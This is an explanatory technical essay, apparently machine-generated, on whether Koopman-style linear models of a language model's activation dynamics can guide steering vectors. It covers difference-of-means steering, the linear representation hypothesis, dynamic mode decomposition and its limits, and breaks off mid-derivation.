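# Can linear models of a language model's activation dynamics support reliable steering?

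## What is a steering vector, and why treat activations as a system that changes over time?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's activations while the model generates text, to change what it writes. Activations are the vectors that the model computes on the way from its input to its next word. Adding the right vector can make the model answer a prompt more positively, refuse it more often or drift towards talking about weddings, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. Researchers usually compute the vector once, from a set of example texts, and then add it unchanged for every new input, but this works only on some inputs.

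One proposed remedy treats activations as a dynamical system, meaning a system whose state changes over time according to a rule. If a linear rule could predict how activations change, an engineer could calculate the later effects of an added vector and choose the vector accordingly. The network is not linear, but Koopman methods describe a nonlinear system in new coordinates where its change over time is linear. Whether this can work for a language model depends on how the model computes its activations and on what counts as "time" inside it.

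### How a language model produces a token

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that process text from left to right as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the network as a row of columns, one for each token, with each column a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks (layers) with the same structure. An embedding matrix at the bottom of each column turns the token into a vector of d numbers. An unembedding matrix at the top turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding), appends it to the text and starts a new column.

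The vector that runs up a column is the residual stream, a view of the architecture that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. No layer replaces this vector. Each layer adds to it twice:

a = h + Attention(Norm(h), earlier tokens)

h_next = a + MLP(Norm(a))

Norm is a normalisation step. In its standard form, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. Because of this step, the effect of an added vector depends on its size relative to the vector it is added to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward network) multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes each token separately.

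Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the token's normalised vector by a separate matrix for each. The weight that token i gives to token j is the softmax, over all j up to i, of q_i · k_j / √d_k, where d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. The output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a sentence begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", and attention at "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road" because the pronoun could still refer to either. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

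Later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same for the rest of the text. Software therefore stores them in the attention cache, often called the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. A change to one token's activations can affect every later token through this cache.

### Making and applying the vector

The term "steering vector" originally meant a vector, found by numerical search, that makes a frozen model produce one particular sentence exactly. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) recounts the work that the term comes from. Subramani and colleagues then averaged such vectors for positive reviews and for negative reviews and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference at strength 0.5 or 1.0 left the sentence "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, but at 1.5 "very bland" became "very tasty". The added vector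 grows smoothly with the strength, but the output is made of discrete words, so it can stay the same over a range of strengths and then change abruptly.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) dropped the numerical search in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations at one layer. It then subtracts one set of activations from the other, multiplies the difference by a chosen coefficient and adds the result to the activations of a new prompt. When a vector for weddings was added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

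A single pair of prompts is a noisy basis for a direction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the answer letter that matches the behaviour, the other with the opposite letter, and h is the activation at that letter in a chosen layer. Because the rest of the text is the same, subtracting one activation from the other should cancel most of what is unrelated to the behaviour. The activation is read at the last token because attention can draw on all the earlier text there. This method, called difference of means, is still a common default. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it after reviewing the alternatives.

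To apply the vector, one replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

where α is the strength. Suppose that activations had two dimensions instead of several thousand, and that three pairs of polite and rude texts gave these (invented) values:

| Pair | Polite | Rude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (5, 2) | (2, 0) | (3, 2) |
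| Mean | (3.33, 2.33) | (1.33, 1.33) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is v = (2, 1). At α = 1, a new text with activation (0, 3) moves to (2, 4), the same activation as the second polite text. At α = 2 it moves to (4, 5), where the second coordinate is larger than in any of the six examples, so we can't tell from the data what the model does there.

One still has to choose the layer, the token positions and the strength α. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, write the edit with a separate α for each layer and position. The usual practice of using one constant α leaves much of this flexibility unused. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also distinguishes between the positions where one extracts and injects the vector, and fixes every choice before using the test answers.

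Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction from developers) at layer 13 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Scaling the vectors by larger multipliers made free-form text visibly worse.

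### Reading a concept and writing it

The usual justification for steering with vectors is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates several meanings of this claim that earlier work did not distinguish. The two that matter most for steering are the reading form, in which a linear function of the activation can measure a concept, and the writing form, in which adding a vector to the activation changes the concept without changing unrelated ones.

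At the very top of the network the connection between the two is short enough to derive. Let λ be the final vector for a context and γ(y) the unembedding vector of token y. The softmax makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · [γ(queen) − γ(king)]

The right-hand side is linear in λ. If γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and similar differences all point in the same direction, the component of λ along that direction determines the log-odds for every such gender pair. Adding αw to λ changes the log-odds of queen over king by αw · [γ(queen) − γ(king)], which is linear in α. This leaves another concept, such as whether the word is capitalized, unchanged only if w is orthogonal to that concept's difference vectors.

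The best direction for reading is therefore not necessarily the best direction for writing. Park and colleagues estimate the writing direction by multiplying the reading direction by the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. After "Long live the", the most probable next token was "king". When they added the male-to-female vector at a strength of 0.2, it became "queen", and by 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five. They found a common direction among the unembedding vectors for 26 of the 27 concepts they examined. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

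This is good evidence about the last layer and the next token, but Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers, where steering tends to work best. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list this mismatch as an open problem in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They also stress that being able to decode a concept from an activation does not mean the model uses that representation to produce its output. In the invented example above, take v · h as a politeness score. The polite texts score 7, 8 and 12 and the rude ones 2, 6 and 4, so a threshold of 6.5 separates them perfectly. Adding v to any activation raises its score by v · v = 5, and would do so even if the later layers ignored the direction altogether.

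Whether a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations) can read a concept depends on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes distinguished white pieces from black with only 62–75% accuracy but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Some concepts do not lie along a line. Other researchers found the days of the week arranged in a circle. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only when it specifies the model, layer, concept and set of texts. That seems right, and claims about how activations change should be equally specific.

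### Two kinds of time

A language model's residual-stream activations form a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer. The cell h(ℓ, t) holds the vector after layer ℓ for token t. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers, so a text of 100 tokens fills 3,200 cells.

Moving up a column goes through the model's layers in exactly 32 steps, and each layer has its own weights. Moving to the right goes from one generation step to the next. There can be as many of these steps as the text needs, and the network applies the same weights at each one, but with a new token and a longer cache. Because of these differences, a linear rule could describe one process well and the other badly.

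The grid also shows how an edit spreads. Adding a steering vector to h(13, t) changes the activations in layers 14 to 32 of the same column and the keys and values those layers store, which affect the upper layers of later columns. It may also change the sampled token, which enters at the bottom of the next column. There is no direct connection from h(13, t) to its neighbour h(13, t+1).

Older recurrent networks are a simpler case because they carry one hidden state from token to token, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the current token. Subramani describes a sentence of T tokens as a trajectory of T + 1 points. Early steering work on these networks added the vector at every step, because its effect would otherwise fade sooner. Among transformer methods, Turner and colleagues add their vector at a subset of positions, typically at the start of the prompt, and rely on the model to carry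 the effect forward. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every position after the prompt, so each new token's activations are shifted again, on top of whatever effect remains from earlier additions.

Most of the evidence that activations change nearly linearly concerns how they change from layer to layer. A rule that maps activations at layer 13 to activations at layer 14 could help predict how an edit alters the next token. Whether the answer is still polite fifty tokens later also depends on how activations change across generation steps.

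### What an average leaves out

Difference of means uses one activation from each example text, taken at one layer and one token, so it doesn't measure what happens after an edit. If every generation step halved a displacement in the direction of v = (2, 1) from the earlier example, about 3% of it would remain after five steps. If every step multiplied it by 1.2, it would be about six times as large after ten. The six example activations are consistent with either case, but the first calls for repeated edits and the second for a single small edit.

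A dynamical model would supply the missing rule. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, survey a growing body of work that treats language models as systems with trajectories, which an operator can direct through prompts, parameters or activations. The simplest useful rule of this kind is

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t)

Here z(t) is a list of quantities computed from the activations at generation step t, u(t) is the edit, and A and B are matrices fitted to data. The same form can describe changes across layers, with t indexing layers instead of generation steps. Once A and B are fitted, choosing an edit that brings z close to a target is a standard problem in linear algebra and control theory, which is much of the appeal of a linear model.

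But one can fit a matrix to almost any sequence of vectors. The fitted model may predict ordinary text well and still predict poorly after an edit, because the edit pushes activations to values that ordinary text seldom produces. Small errors at each step may add up over a long answer, and the list z may omit the quantity that determines the behaviour. Before relying on a linear model to choose an edit, one therefore needs to know what z must contain, for how many generation steps the predictions must hold, and over what range of inputs and edit sizes A and B must correctly predict the difference between the steered text and the text the language model would otherwise have written.

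## How does a Koopman model make nonlinear dynamics linear, and when can it not?

In the rule z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t), the list z can contain any numbers computed from a system's state, including squares, products and the outputs of a second neural network. Koopman theory studies which of these numbers change linearly over time even when the state does not. Bernard Koopman introduced the idea in 1931 for mechanical systems, and engineers now apply it to fluid flows, robots and power grids.

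### Tracking observables instead of states

Suppose a state x changes according to x(t+1) = F(x(t)), where F can be any function. An observable g assigns a number to each state, such as its first coordinate or the square of that coordinate. The Koopman operator K turns g into a new function, whose value at x is the value g will have one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear whatever F is, because for any observables g₁ and g₂ and any numbers a and b

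K(a g₁ + b g₂)(x) = a g₁(F(x)) + b g₂(F(x)) = a (Kg₁)(x) + b (Kg₂)(x)

K is linear even though F is not, because F is applied inside g, while the adding and scaling happen outside it. In the standard review, *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems*, Brunton, Budišić and colleagues (2021) describe this as trading nonlinear dynamics on a state with finitely many coordinates for a linear operator on an infinite-dimensional space of functions.

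Computing with K requires a finite matrix. *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) gives the condition for that matrix to be exact. K must take every weighted sum of some finite set of observables to another weighted sum of the same observables. The space of these sums is then called Koopman-invariant, and the set is said to close. For the model to predict the state, the space must also include the state's coordinates.

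An eigenfunction φ is a nonzero observable that K only multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue. Then φ(x(t)) = λᵗ φ(x(0)), so φ decays if λ is smaller than 1 in magnitude and grows if it is larger. A pair of complex eigenvalues produces an oscillation. If the coordinates of the state are weighted sums of eigenfunctions, the whole trajectory has a formula:

x(t) = Σⱼ λⱼᵗ φⱼ(x(0)) vⱼ

The vectors vⱼ are the Koopman modes. Each mode is a pattern across the coordinates of the state, φⱼ(x(0)) is the pattern's initial strength, and λⱼ is its rate of change.

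### A nonlinear system that needs one extra observable

Take a state with two coordinates that change as follows:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + x₁(t)²

No 2-by-2 matrix can reproduce this rule, because of the square. But the square itself changes in a simple way. When x₁ shrinks to 0.9 of its value, x₁² shrinks to 0.81 of its value. The lifted vector y = (x₁, x₂, x₁²) therefore obeys an exact linear rule:

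```
         | 0.9   0     0    |
y(t+1) = | 0     0.5   1    | y(t)
         | 0     0     0.81 |
```

From the state (2, 1), the original rule gives x₁ = 1.8 and x₂ = 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, so the new x₁² is 1.8² = 3.24. The matrix takes the lifted vector (2, 1, 4) to the same values, (0.9 × 2, 0.5 × 1 + 4, 0.81 × 4) = (1.8, 4.5, 3.24).

The eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. The eigenfunctions for 0.9 and 0.81 are x₁ and x₁². The one for 0.5 is φ = x₂ − x₁²/0.31, since its next value is

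0.5 x₂ + x₁² − 0.81 x₁²/0.31 = 0.5 (x₂ − x₁²/0.31)

Solving for x₂ gives x₂(t) = 0.5ᵗ φ(x(0)) + 0.81ᵗ x₁(0)²/0.31. Starting from (2, 1), this is about −11.9 × 0.5ᵗ + 12.9 × 0.81ᵗ, so x₂ is 5.49 after two steps and 1.56 after ten, and we can calculate the tenth step without calculating the nine before it. Although every eigenvalue is below 1, x₂ rises from 1 to 5.49 before it decays. The eigenvalues determine the long-run behavior, but the first few steps also depend on how the modes combine.

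The third lifted coordinate is always the square of the first. The matrix can multiply a vector such as (2, 1, 7), but no state of the original system corresponds to that vector, because 7 is not the square of 2. An engineer who plans in lifted coordinates has to use only vectors that the system can produce.

*Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Brunton et al., 2015) constructs a family of systems like this one by replacing the square with any polynomial in x₁ and adding each power that appears in it as an observable. The set closes because x₁ changes at a rate proportional to itself, and so does each of its powers.

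### Fitting the matrix from data

When nobody knows F, one has to estimate the matrix from recorded states. The basic method, dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), comes from fluid dynamics and has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of snapshots, each consisting of a state and its successor. Put the first members of the pairs in the columns of a matrix X and the second members in the same columns of X′. The pairs can come from different trajectories.
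2. Look for the matrix A that minimises the sum of squared errors ‖X′ − AX‖². The solution is A = X′X⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X.
3. If the state is long, avoid computing A in full. Use the singular value decomposition X ≈ U Σ V*, keeping only the r directions in which the snapshots vary most, and compute the much smaller r-by-r matrix Ã = U* X′ V Σ⁻¹.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Ã. Each eigenvector w gives a mode X′ V Σ⁻¹ w in the original coordinates.

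The truncation in step 3 ranks directions by variance, so a small r may discard a direction that has little variance but a large effect on later states.

Extended DMD applies the same least-squares fit to a dictionary, a list of observables ψ(x) that the user chooses in advance. It computes ψ for both states in each pair and fits a matrix that maps ψ(x) to ψ(x′). A second matrix, C, recovers the state from the observables. If the dictionary includes the state's coordinates, C just selects them.

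The two-variable example shows how much the dictionary matters. Suppose the data consist of the pairs (1, 1) → (0.9, 1.5) and (2, 1) → (1.8, 4.5). Ordinary DMD fits both pairs perfectly by predicting 0.9 x₁ for the next x₁ and 3 x₁ − 1.5 x₂ for the next x₂. But the fitted matrix has an eigenvalue of −1.5, so it predicts an oscillation that grows by half at every step, while the true system decays to zero. Extended DMD recovers the exact 3-by-3 matrix if we add the pair (0, 1) → (0, 0.5) and use the dictionary (x₁, x₂, x₁²).

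Choosing x₁² as an observable requires knowing the system, and including every candidate takes a lot of computation. For a state of 4,096 numbers, a common length for activations in a mid-sized language model, the squares and pairwise products alone add about 8.4 million observables. Kernel methods avoid listing the observables by working with a matrix of similarities between snapshots. One can also train a neural network to compute ψ while fitting the matrix of the linear model. The review by Brunton and colleagues describes training objectives that penalise the error after several steps as well as after one.

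Sometimes the recorded numbers leave out part of the state. The review gives the example of a single measurement that follows a sine wave, s(t) = sin(ωt). DMD on s alone finds one real eigenvalue and misses the oscillation, because the same value of s occurs both on the way up and on the way down. Adding the previous measurement solves the problem, since

s(t+1) = 2 cos(ω) s(t) − s(t−1)

is an exact linear rule. Adding past measurements to the list in this way is called using delay coordinates. Measurement noise is harder to remove. It biases DMD's eigenvalues, and collecting more data reduces their scatter but leaves the bias. One remedy is to fit the dynamics both forward and backward in time and average the two results.

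### Judging a fit

The DMD fit with the eigenvalue −1.5 had no error on its two training pairs, but at the new state (0, 1) it predicts x₂ = −1.5, where the true value is 0.5. A model therefore needs to be tested on held-out data, meaning data not used in the fit. Neighbouring snapshots from one trajectory are often nearly identical, so holding out whole trajectories is safer than holding out random pairs.

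A common measure of accuracy is

R² = 1 − Σ ‖x′ − x̂′‖² / Σ ‖x′ − x̄′‖²

where x̂′ is the predicted next state and x̄′ is the average next state. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement over always predicting the average. But a high R² can come from slow change alone. Suppose that states lie at an average squared distance of 100 from their mean and that the average squared change in one step is 4. The identity baseline, which predicts that nothing will change, then has an R² of about 0.96. A fitted model with a squared error of 3 has an R² of 0.97, which looks excellent, but it has removed only a quarter of the baseline's error. For a system that changes slowly, the improvement over the identity baseline is much more informative than R². A few coordinates with very large variance can also dominate R² and hide poor predictions of all the others.

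Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023) point out in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* that a constant function changes linearly in every system but contains no information about the state. A network that learns the lift can therefore have a tiny error in lifted coordinates because its observables are nearly constant. The error has to be measured on the recovered state, or on whatever quantity the user cares about.

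One-step error is the error when the model starts from the true previous state. In a rollout, the model starts from one true state and then feeds its own predictions back in. Let r(t) be the one-step error at time t, so that z(t+1) = A z(t) + r(t) for the true lifted state. The prediction follows ẑ(t+1) = A ẑ(t), and subtracting one from the other shows that the rollout error e = z − ẑ obeys

e(t+1) = A e(t) + r(t)

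In a rollout, the matrix A that advances the state also multiplies the error from earlier steps. In one dimension, with a constant one-step error r, the rollout error never exceeds 2r if A = 0.5. It approaches 100r if A = 0.99, and reaches about 209r after 50 steps if A = 1.05. The DMD fit above predicts the first step from (2, 1) perfectly, but at the second step it predicts x₂ = −1.35, when the true value is 5.49.

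Errors in the eigenvalues also compound. After 50 steps, a quantity with eigenvalue 0.99 keeps 61% of its starting value, while one with eigenvalue 0.95 keeps 8%. Mistaking one eigenvalue for the other causes an error of only four percentage points after the first step, but leads to a wrong prediction about whether an effect lasts.

Recovering the state after each step and recomputing the observables from it can reduce rollout error. In the example, this keeps the third coordinate equal to the square of the first. But the resulting predictor is nonlinear, so the formula with powers of λ and the standard methods for choosing inputs to a linear system no longer apply.

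### When no finite list closes

If x₁ instead becomes 0.9 x₁ + 0.1 x₁², no finite list of powers gives an exact linear model. The next value of x₁² is then 0.81 x₁² + 0.18 x₁³ + 0.01 x₁⁴, so the list needs x₁³ and x₁⁴, whose next values contain powers up to x₁⁸, and so on. Extended DMD therefore approximates K by projecting its output back onto a chosen finite list. According to the review by Brunton and colleagues, this approximation converges to K for each observable, under suitable conditions on the system, as the data increase and the list grows to cover the whole function space. This kind of convergence does not guarantee correct eigenvalues or determine how large a list to choose.

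A pendulum poses a different difficulty, because its frequency depends on how far it swings. In suitable coordinates, a quantity I stays constant while an angle θ advances by I at every step. The natural observable for the oscillation is e^(iθ), which K turns into e^(iI) e^(iθ). The multiplier e^(iI) varies with the size of the swing, so it is not an eigenvalue. Applying K again gives e^(2iI) e^(iθ), another new function, and the list keeps growing. Such a system has a continuous spectrum, meaning that its frequencies cover a continuous range, whereas a finite matrix has only finitely many eigenvalues. The review describes a neural network that keeps the description compact by computing a separate frequency for each swing, but the resulting model no longer uses a single fixed matrix.

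Extended DMD returns as many eigenvalues as the dictionary has observables, whether or not the system has that many. To tell a real one from a spurious one, take the candidate eigenfunction φ and measure how badly it breaks its own definition on held-out pairs:

residual² = Σ |φ(x′) − λ φ(x)|² / Σ |φ(x)|²

For the eigenvalue −1.5 found above, the candidate is x₂ − 1.25 x₁. At (0, 1) it equals 1, and one step later it equals 0.5 instead of −1.5, so its residual is 2. The candidate for 0.9 is x₁, and its residual is zero on any data from the system. *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems* (Colbrook and Townsend, 2021) developed this kind of check into an algorithm called residual DMD. It was the first algorithm to compute the spectra of general Koopman operators from snapshots with proofs of convergence and no spurious eigenvalues.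 It can also test a dictionary learned by a neural network.

The theory so far assumes that the same F applies at every step. If the rule varies, as it does from layer to layer in a language model, each step has its own operator, and the eigenvalues of the separate matrices may not show whether the state grows or shrinks over several steps. Suppose one matrix takes (a, b) to (2b, 0) and another takes (a, b) to (0, 2a). Each has zero as its only eigenvalue, and applying either one twice gives zero. But applying the first and then the second takes (a, b) to (0, 4b), so b quadruples every two steps.

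If the step is random, the usual definition of (Kg)(x) is the expected value of g one step later. This operator is also linear, but it predicts averages. For example, if the system moves to +1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected next state is 0, which the system never reaches.

### Systems with several equilibria

An equilibrium, or fixed point, is a state the system never leaves once there. The rule that takes x to 0.9x + 0.1x² has two, at 0 and 1. Brunton and colleagues claimed in 2015 that no finite set of observables that includes the state can close for any system with more than one fixed point. They reasoned that a finite-dimensional linear system has only one.

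This overlooks the case where the system y(t+1) = A y(t) has a line or plane of fixed points, which happens when 1 is an eigenvalue of A. The lifted states usually fill only a curved surface inside the linear space, and that surface might cross a line of fixed points in exactly two places.

Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, built such a surface. They start from a linear system in three dimensions, dx/dt = y, dy/dt = x, dz/dt = 0, in which every point on the z-axis is a fixed point and every trajectory stays at its own height z. They take the horizontal planes at heights 0 and 1, cut a quarter out of each, and join the cut edges with a smooth sheet made of complete trajectories. The resulting surface has the shape of a bent plane and meets the z-axis twice. Motion on it is a smooth two-dimensional system with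 two equilibria, yet the three observables x, y and z describe it linearly. They also obtain a 20-dimensional lift that contains the state by using polynomials of these observables up to degree three. They prove that for any number of dimensions above one, and any finite number of isolated equilibria, some smooth system has a lift of this kind, so the general claim of 2015 is false.

A narrower version is true. Liu and colleagues consider systems in continuous time on a connected region, and define a limit set as the set of states that a trajectory approaches or keeps returning to, such as an equilibrium or a repeating cycle. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

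- The lift is continuous and leads to a finite-dimensional linear system.
- Every trajectory stays within a compact part of the region, so that none runs off to infinity or towards a missing boundary point.
- The region contains more than one limit set, but at most countably many.

Under these assumptions, the lift maps all the limit sets to the same image, so two different equilibria have identical lifted coordinates. The state therefore cannot be recovered from those coordinates, and no lift that meets the assumptions can contain the state.

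The core of the argument also applies to the rule x → 0.9x + 0.1x² on the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose a continuous lift ψ makes this rule linear. Every starting point below 1 converges to 0, so its lifted trajectory converges to ψ(0). In a linear system, the starting points that converge to a given point form a closed set, meaning the set contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its points. The set of points that converge to ψ(0) includes ψ(0.9), ψ(0.99), ψ(0.999) and so on. These approach ψ(1) because ψ is continuous, so the set also includes ψ(1), and the trajectory from ψ(1) must converge to ψ(0). But 1 is an equilibrium, so that trajectory stays at ψ(1), and ψ(1) must equal ψ(0).

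All three assumptions are necessary, because a linear model can exist when any one of them fails. In Arathoon and Kvalheim's system, some trajectories run off to infinity. Liu and colleagues give a discontinuous lift that keeps three equilibria distinct. A linear system with a line of equilibria has uncountably many limit sets and needs no lift.

Arathoon and Kvalheim list two further obstacles to a smooth, invertible lift. One is a trajectory that leads from one equilibrium to another or back to the same one, and the other is having more than one stable equilibrium. The second is more serious for control, because people often control a system to move it from one stable behaviour to another. For example, the Duffing system with friction models a particle that can settle in either of two valleys, and no exact finite linear model that contains the state can cover both.

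A Koopman model can often linearise the dynamics around one equilibrium. For dx/dt = x² − 1, the observable (x + 1)/(x − 1) decays at the constant rate 2 everywhere below x = 1. It exactly describes the approach to the equilibrium at x = −1, but becomes infinite at the other equilibrium, x = 1. Many researchers therefore recommend a separate model for each basin of attraction, the set of states that lead to the same equilibrium.

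These theorems concern exact models that hold for all time. Liu and colleagues extend theirs to lifts learned from data, but only if the lifts fit the data perfectly. As the data cover the region more densely and the interval between snapshots shrinks, their result rules out any continuous lift that keeps the limit sets apart. A model with a small error can still keep two equilibria apart for a limited number of steps, but that number has to be measured.

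### Adding an input

The term B u(t) assumes that an input changes the observables by the same amount in every state. This usually fails for nonlinear observables. Suppose that during a short time step h an input u adds hu to a coordinate x. The observable x² becomes

(x + hu)² = x² + 2h x u + h² u²

The middle term is a product of the state and the input. The same positive input raises x² a lot when x is large, hardly at all when x is near zero, and lowers it when x is negative enough. The last term becomes negligible as h shrinks. What remains is a bilinear model, linear in the observables for a fixed input and linear in the input for fixed observables:

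z(t+1) = A z(t) + (B z(t)) u(t)

If z includes the constant 1 as an observable, this form also covers inputs that shift an observable by a fixed amount. In the two-variable example, the observable x₁² has the same problem whenever an input acts on x₁.

In *Linear predictors for nonlinear dynamical systems*, Korda and Mezić (2016) extend the Koopman operator to systems with inputs by treating the current state and the entire sequence of future inputs as one large state. The operator is still linear, but its observables can include products of state and input, such as x·u. To get a model of the form A z + B u, they allow only observables that are a function of the state plus a linear function of the inputs. They then fit A and B together by least squares.

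They chose this form for convenience. In model predictive control, a computer plans a series of inputs over a limited number of steps, applies the first, measures the new state and plans again. With a linear model and a quadratic cost, the planning problem is convex, so a solver can find the best plan quickly and reliably. With a bilinear model and a single input, the state after two steps is (A + B u(1))(A + B u(0)) z(0). This contains the product u(0)u(1), so the problem is generally not convex.

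The bilinear form has the better theoretical support. Korda and Mezić note that its predictions can converge to the true trajectories as the number of observables grows, if the system runs in continuous time, the time step tends to zero, and the input enters the rate of change linearly. A bilinear model with finitely many observables is exact only if the observables' rates of change without input, and the changes each input adds to those rates, are all linear combinations of the observables. In their review, Brunton and colleagues report later work by Bruder and colleagues in which bilinear models became more accurate as the number of observables grew, while linear ones did not necessarily improve.

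Controllers that use linear models have nevertheless worked well on many nonlinear systems, including robots and simulated fluid flows. This is partly because the controller measures the state again after every step, so prediction errors have little time to build up. According to the review, model predictive control can work with models that predict very poorly, and researchers rarely check whether their fitted eigenfunctions behave linearly. Success with feedback is therefore weak evidence that a linear model can be used to choose a fixed edit in advance, since nothing then corrects the errors along the way.

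## If the dynamics were linear, what would a steering vector do?

Suppose for the moment that activations need no lift, and that at some fixed layer the activation changes from one generation step to the next by

h(t+1) = A h(t) + c

where A is a constant matrix and c a constant vector. Start two runs from the same activation and add αv to one of them at step 0. Both runs follow a rule with the same c, so subtracting one from the other removes it, and the difference d between the runs obeys

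d(t+1) = A d(t), with d(0) = αv

After n steps the difference is αAⁿv. A linear readout is a score of the form w · h, such as the politeness score in the earlier example. Steering changes it by

α w · Aⁿ v

This propagation formula contains neither the starting activation nor c. It still holds if c varies from step to step, as long as both runs have the same sequence of c vectors.

Take these invented values:

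```
A = | 0.5   1   |      v = (0, 1)      w = (1, 0)
    | 0     0.8 |
```

At strength 1, the edit leaves the score unchanged at first, because v has no component along w. Compared with no edit, the score is 1 higher after one step, 1.3 higher after two, and 0.35 higher after ten. A vector can therefore steer a score that it does not immediately change. Something similar happens across the layers of real models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents vectors that make a model carry out a task, even though the model's unembedding matrix maps them to incoherent tokens.

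### Four testable predictions

If the formula holds, a researcher who steers a model and measures the score should find that:

1. The effect is proportional to the strength. Doubling α doubles it, and changing the sign of α reverses it.
2. The effect is the same in every context.
3. The effect grows or decays over the steps at rates set by the eigenvalues of A.
4. The effects of two vectors add.

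Log-odds are a suitable measure for testing whether a steering vector's effect is proportional to α, because they have no upper limit and are a linear function of the activation at the top of the network. A probability cannot keep rising in proportion to α, because it cannot exceed 1. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use log-odds and find that they change roughly linearly with α only at small strengths.

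If the dynamics are linear, a steering vector shifts the score by the same amount in every context, but that shift may not change the text. Suppose the model answers politely whenever the score is above 0. A shift of +1 then changes the answer if the score was −0.5, but not if it was −3. So linear dynamics can explain a vector that works on some inputs and has no visible effect on others, but not one that raises the score on some inputs and lowers it on others.

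For the rates, assume that A has a full set of eigenvectors. The formula then splits into one term per eigenvalue:

w · Aⁿ v = Σⱼ aⱼ λⱼⁿ

The weights aⱼ depend on w and v but not on the context. In the example, the sum is (0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ)/0.3. Like x₂ in the last section, the sum rises before it falls, and after many steps it is multiplied by about 0.8 at each step. A researcher who measures only the first two or three steps could easily mistake a decaying effect for a growing one.

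Even when the effects of steering vectors are additive, a vector can affect concepts other than its own. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts represented in two dimensions. Their directions cannot all be orthogonal, so steering one concept moves the others. Linear dynamics would not prevent these side effects, but one could measure them once for each vector and add them up for any combination.

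Some of the four predictions are stronger than others. If adding v₂ has the same effect in every context, it has that effect in a context where v₁ is already present, so the effect of adding both is the sum of their separate effects. Adding the same vector twice then doubles the effect, and if the model responds continuously, the effect is proportional to the vector's strength. But proportionality does not imply that the effect is the same in every context. For example, if the next score is the product h₁h₂ of two coordinates, adding α to h₁ changes the score by αh₂. This change is proportional to α in any one context, but the slope h₂ differs between contexts and can be negative. Finding that a vector's effect is proportional to its strength on each prompt tested is therefore weak evidence that the vector will work on the next prompt.

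Across layers, each layer has its own matrix, so the product of the matrices above the edited layer replaces Aⁿ. Effects are still proportional and additive, but the eigenvalues of the separate matrices no longer determine whether they grow or decay. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, apply this version to GPT-2 models. For each prompt, they compute a separate set of matrices. These are Jacobians, which describe how a layer's output responds to a small change around a particular activation. The resulting model, which they describe as local, covers small edits within one prompt and does not predict that two prompts respond alike.

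### Pushing at every step

Many steering methods add the vector at every generation step instead of once. If each step adds the same vector u, the difference between the runs obeys d(t+1) = A d(t) + u. Starting from no difference, it is

d(n) = (I + A + A² + … + Aⁿ⁻¹) u

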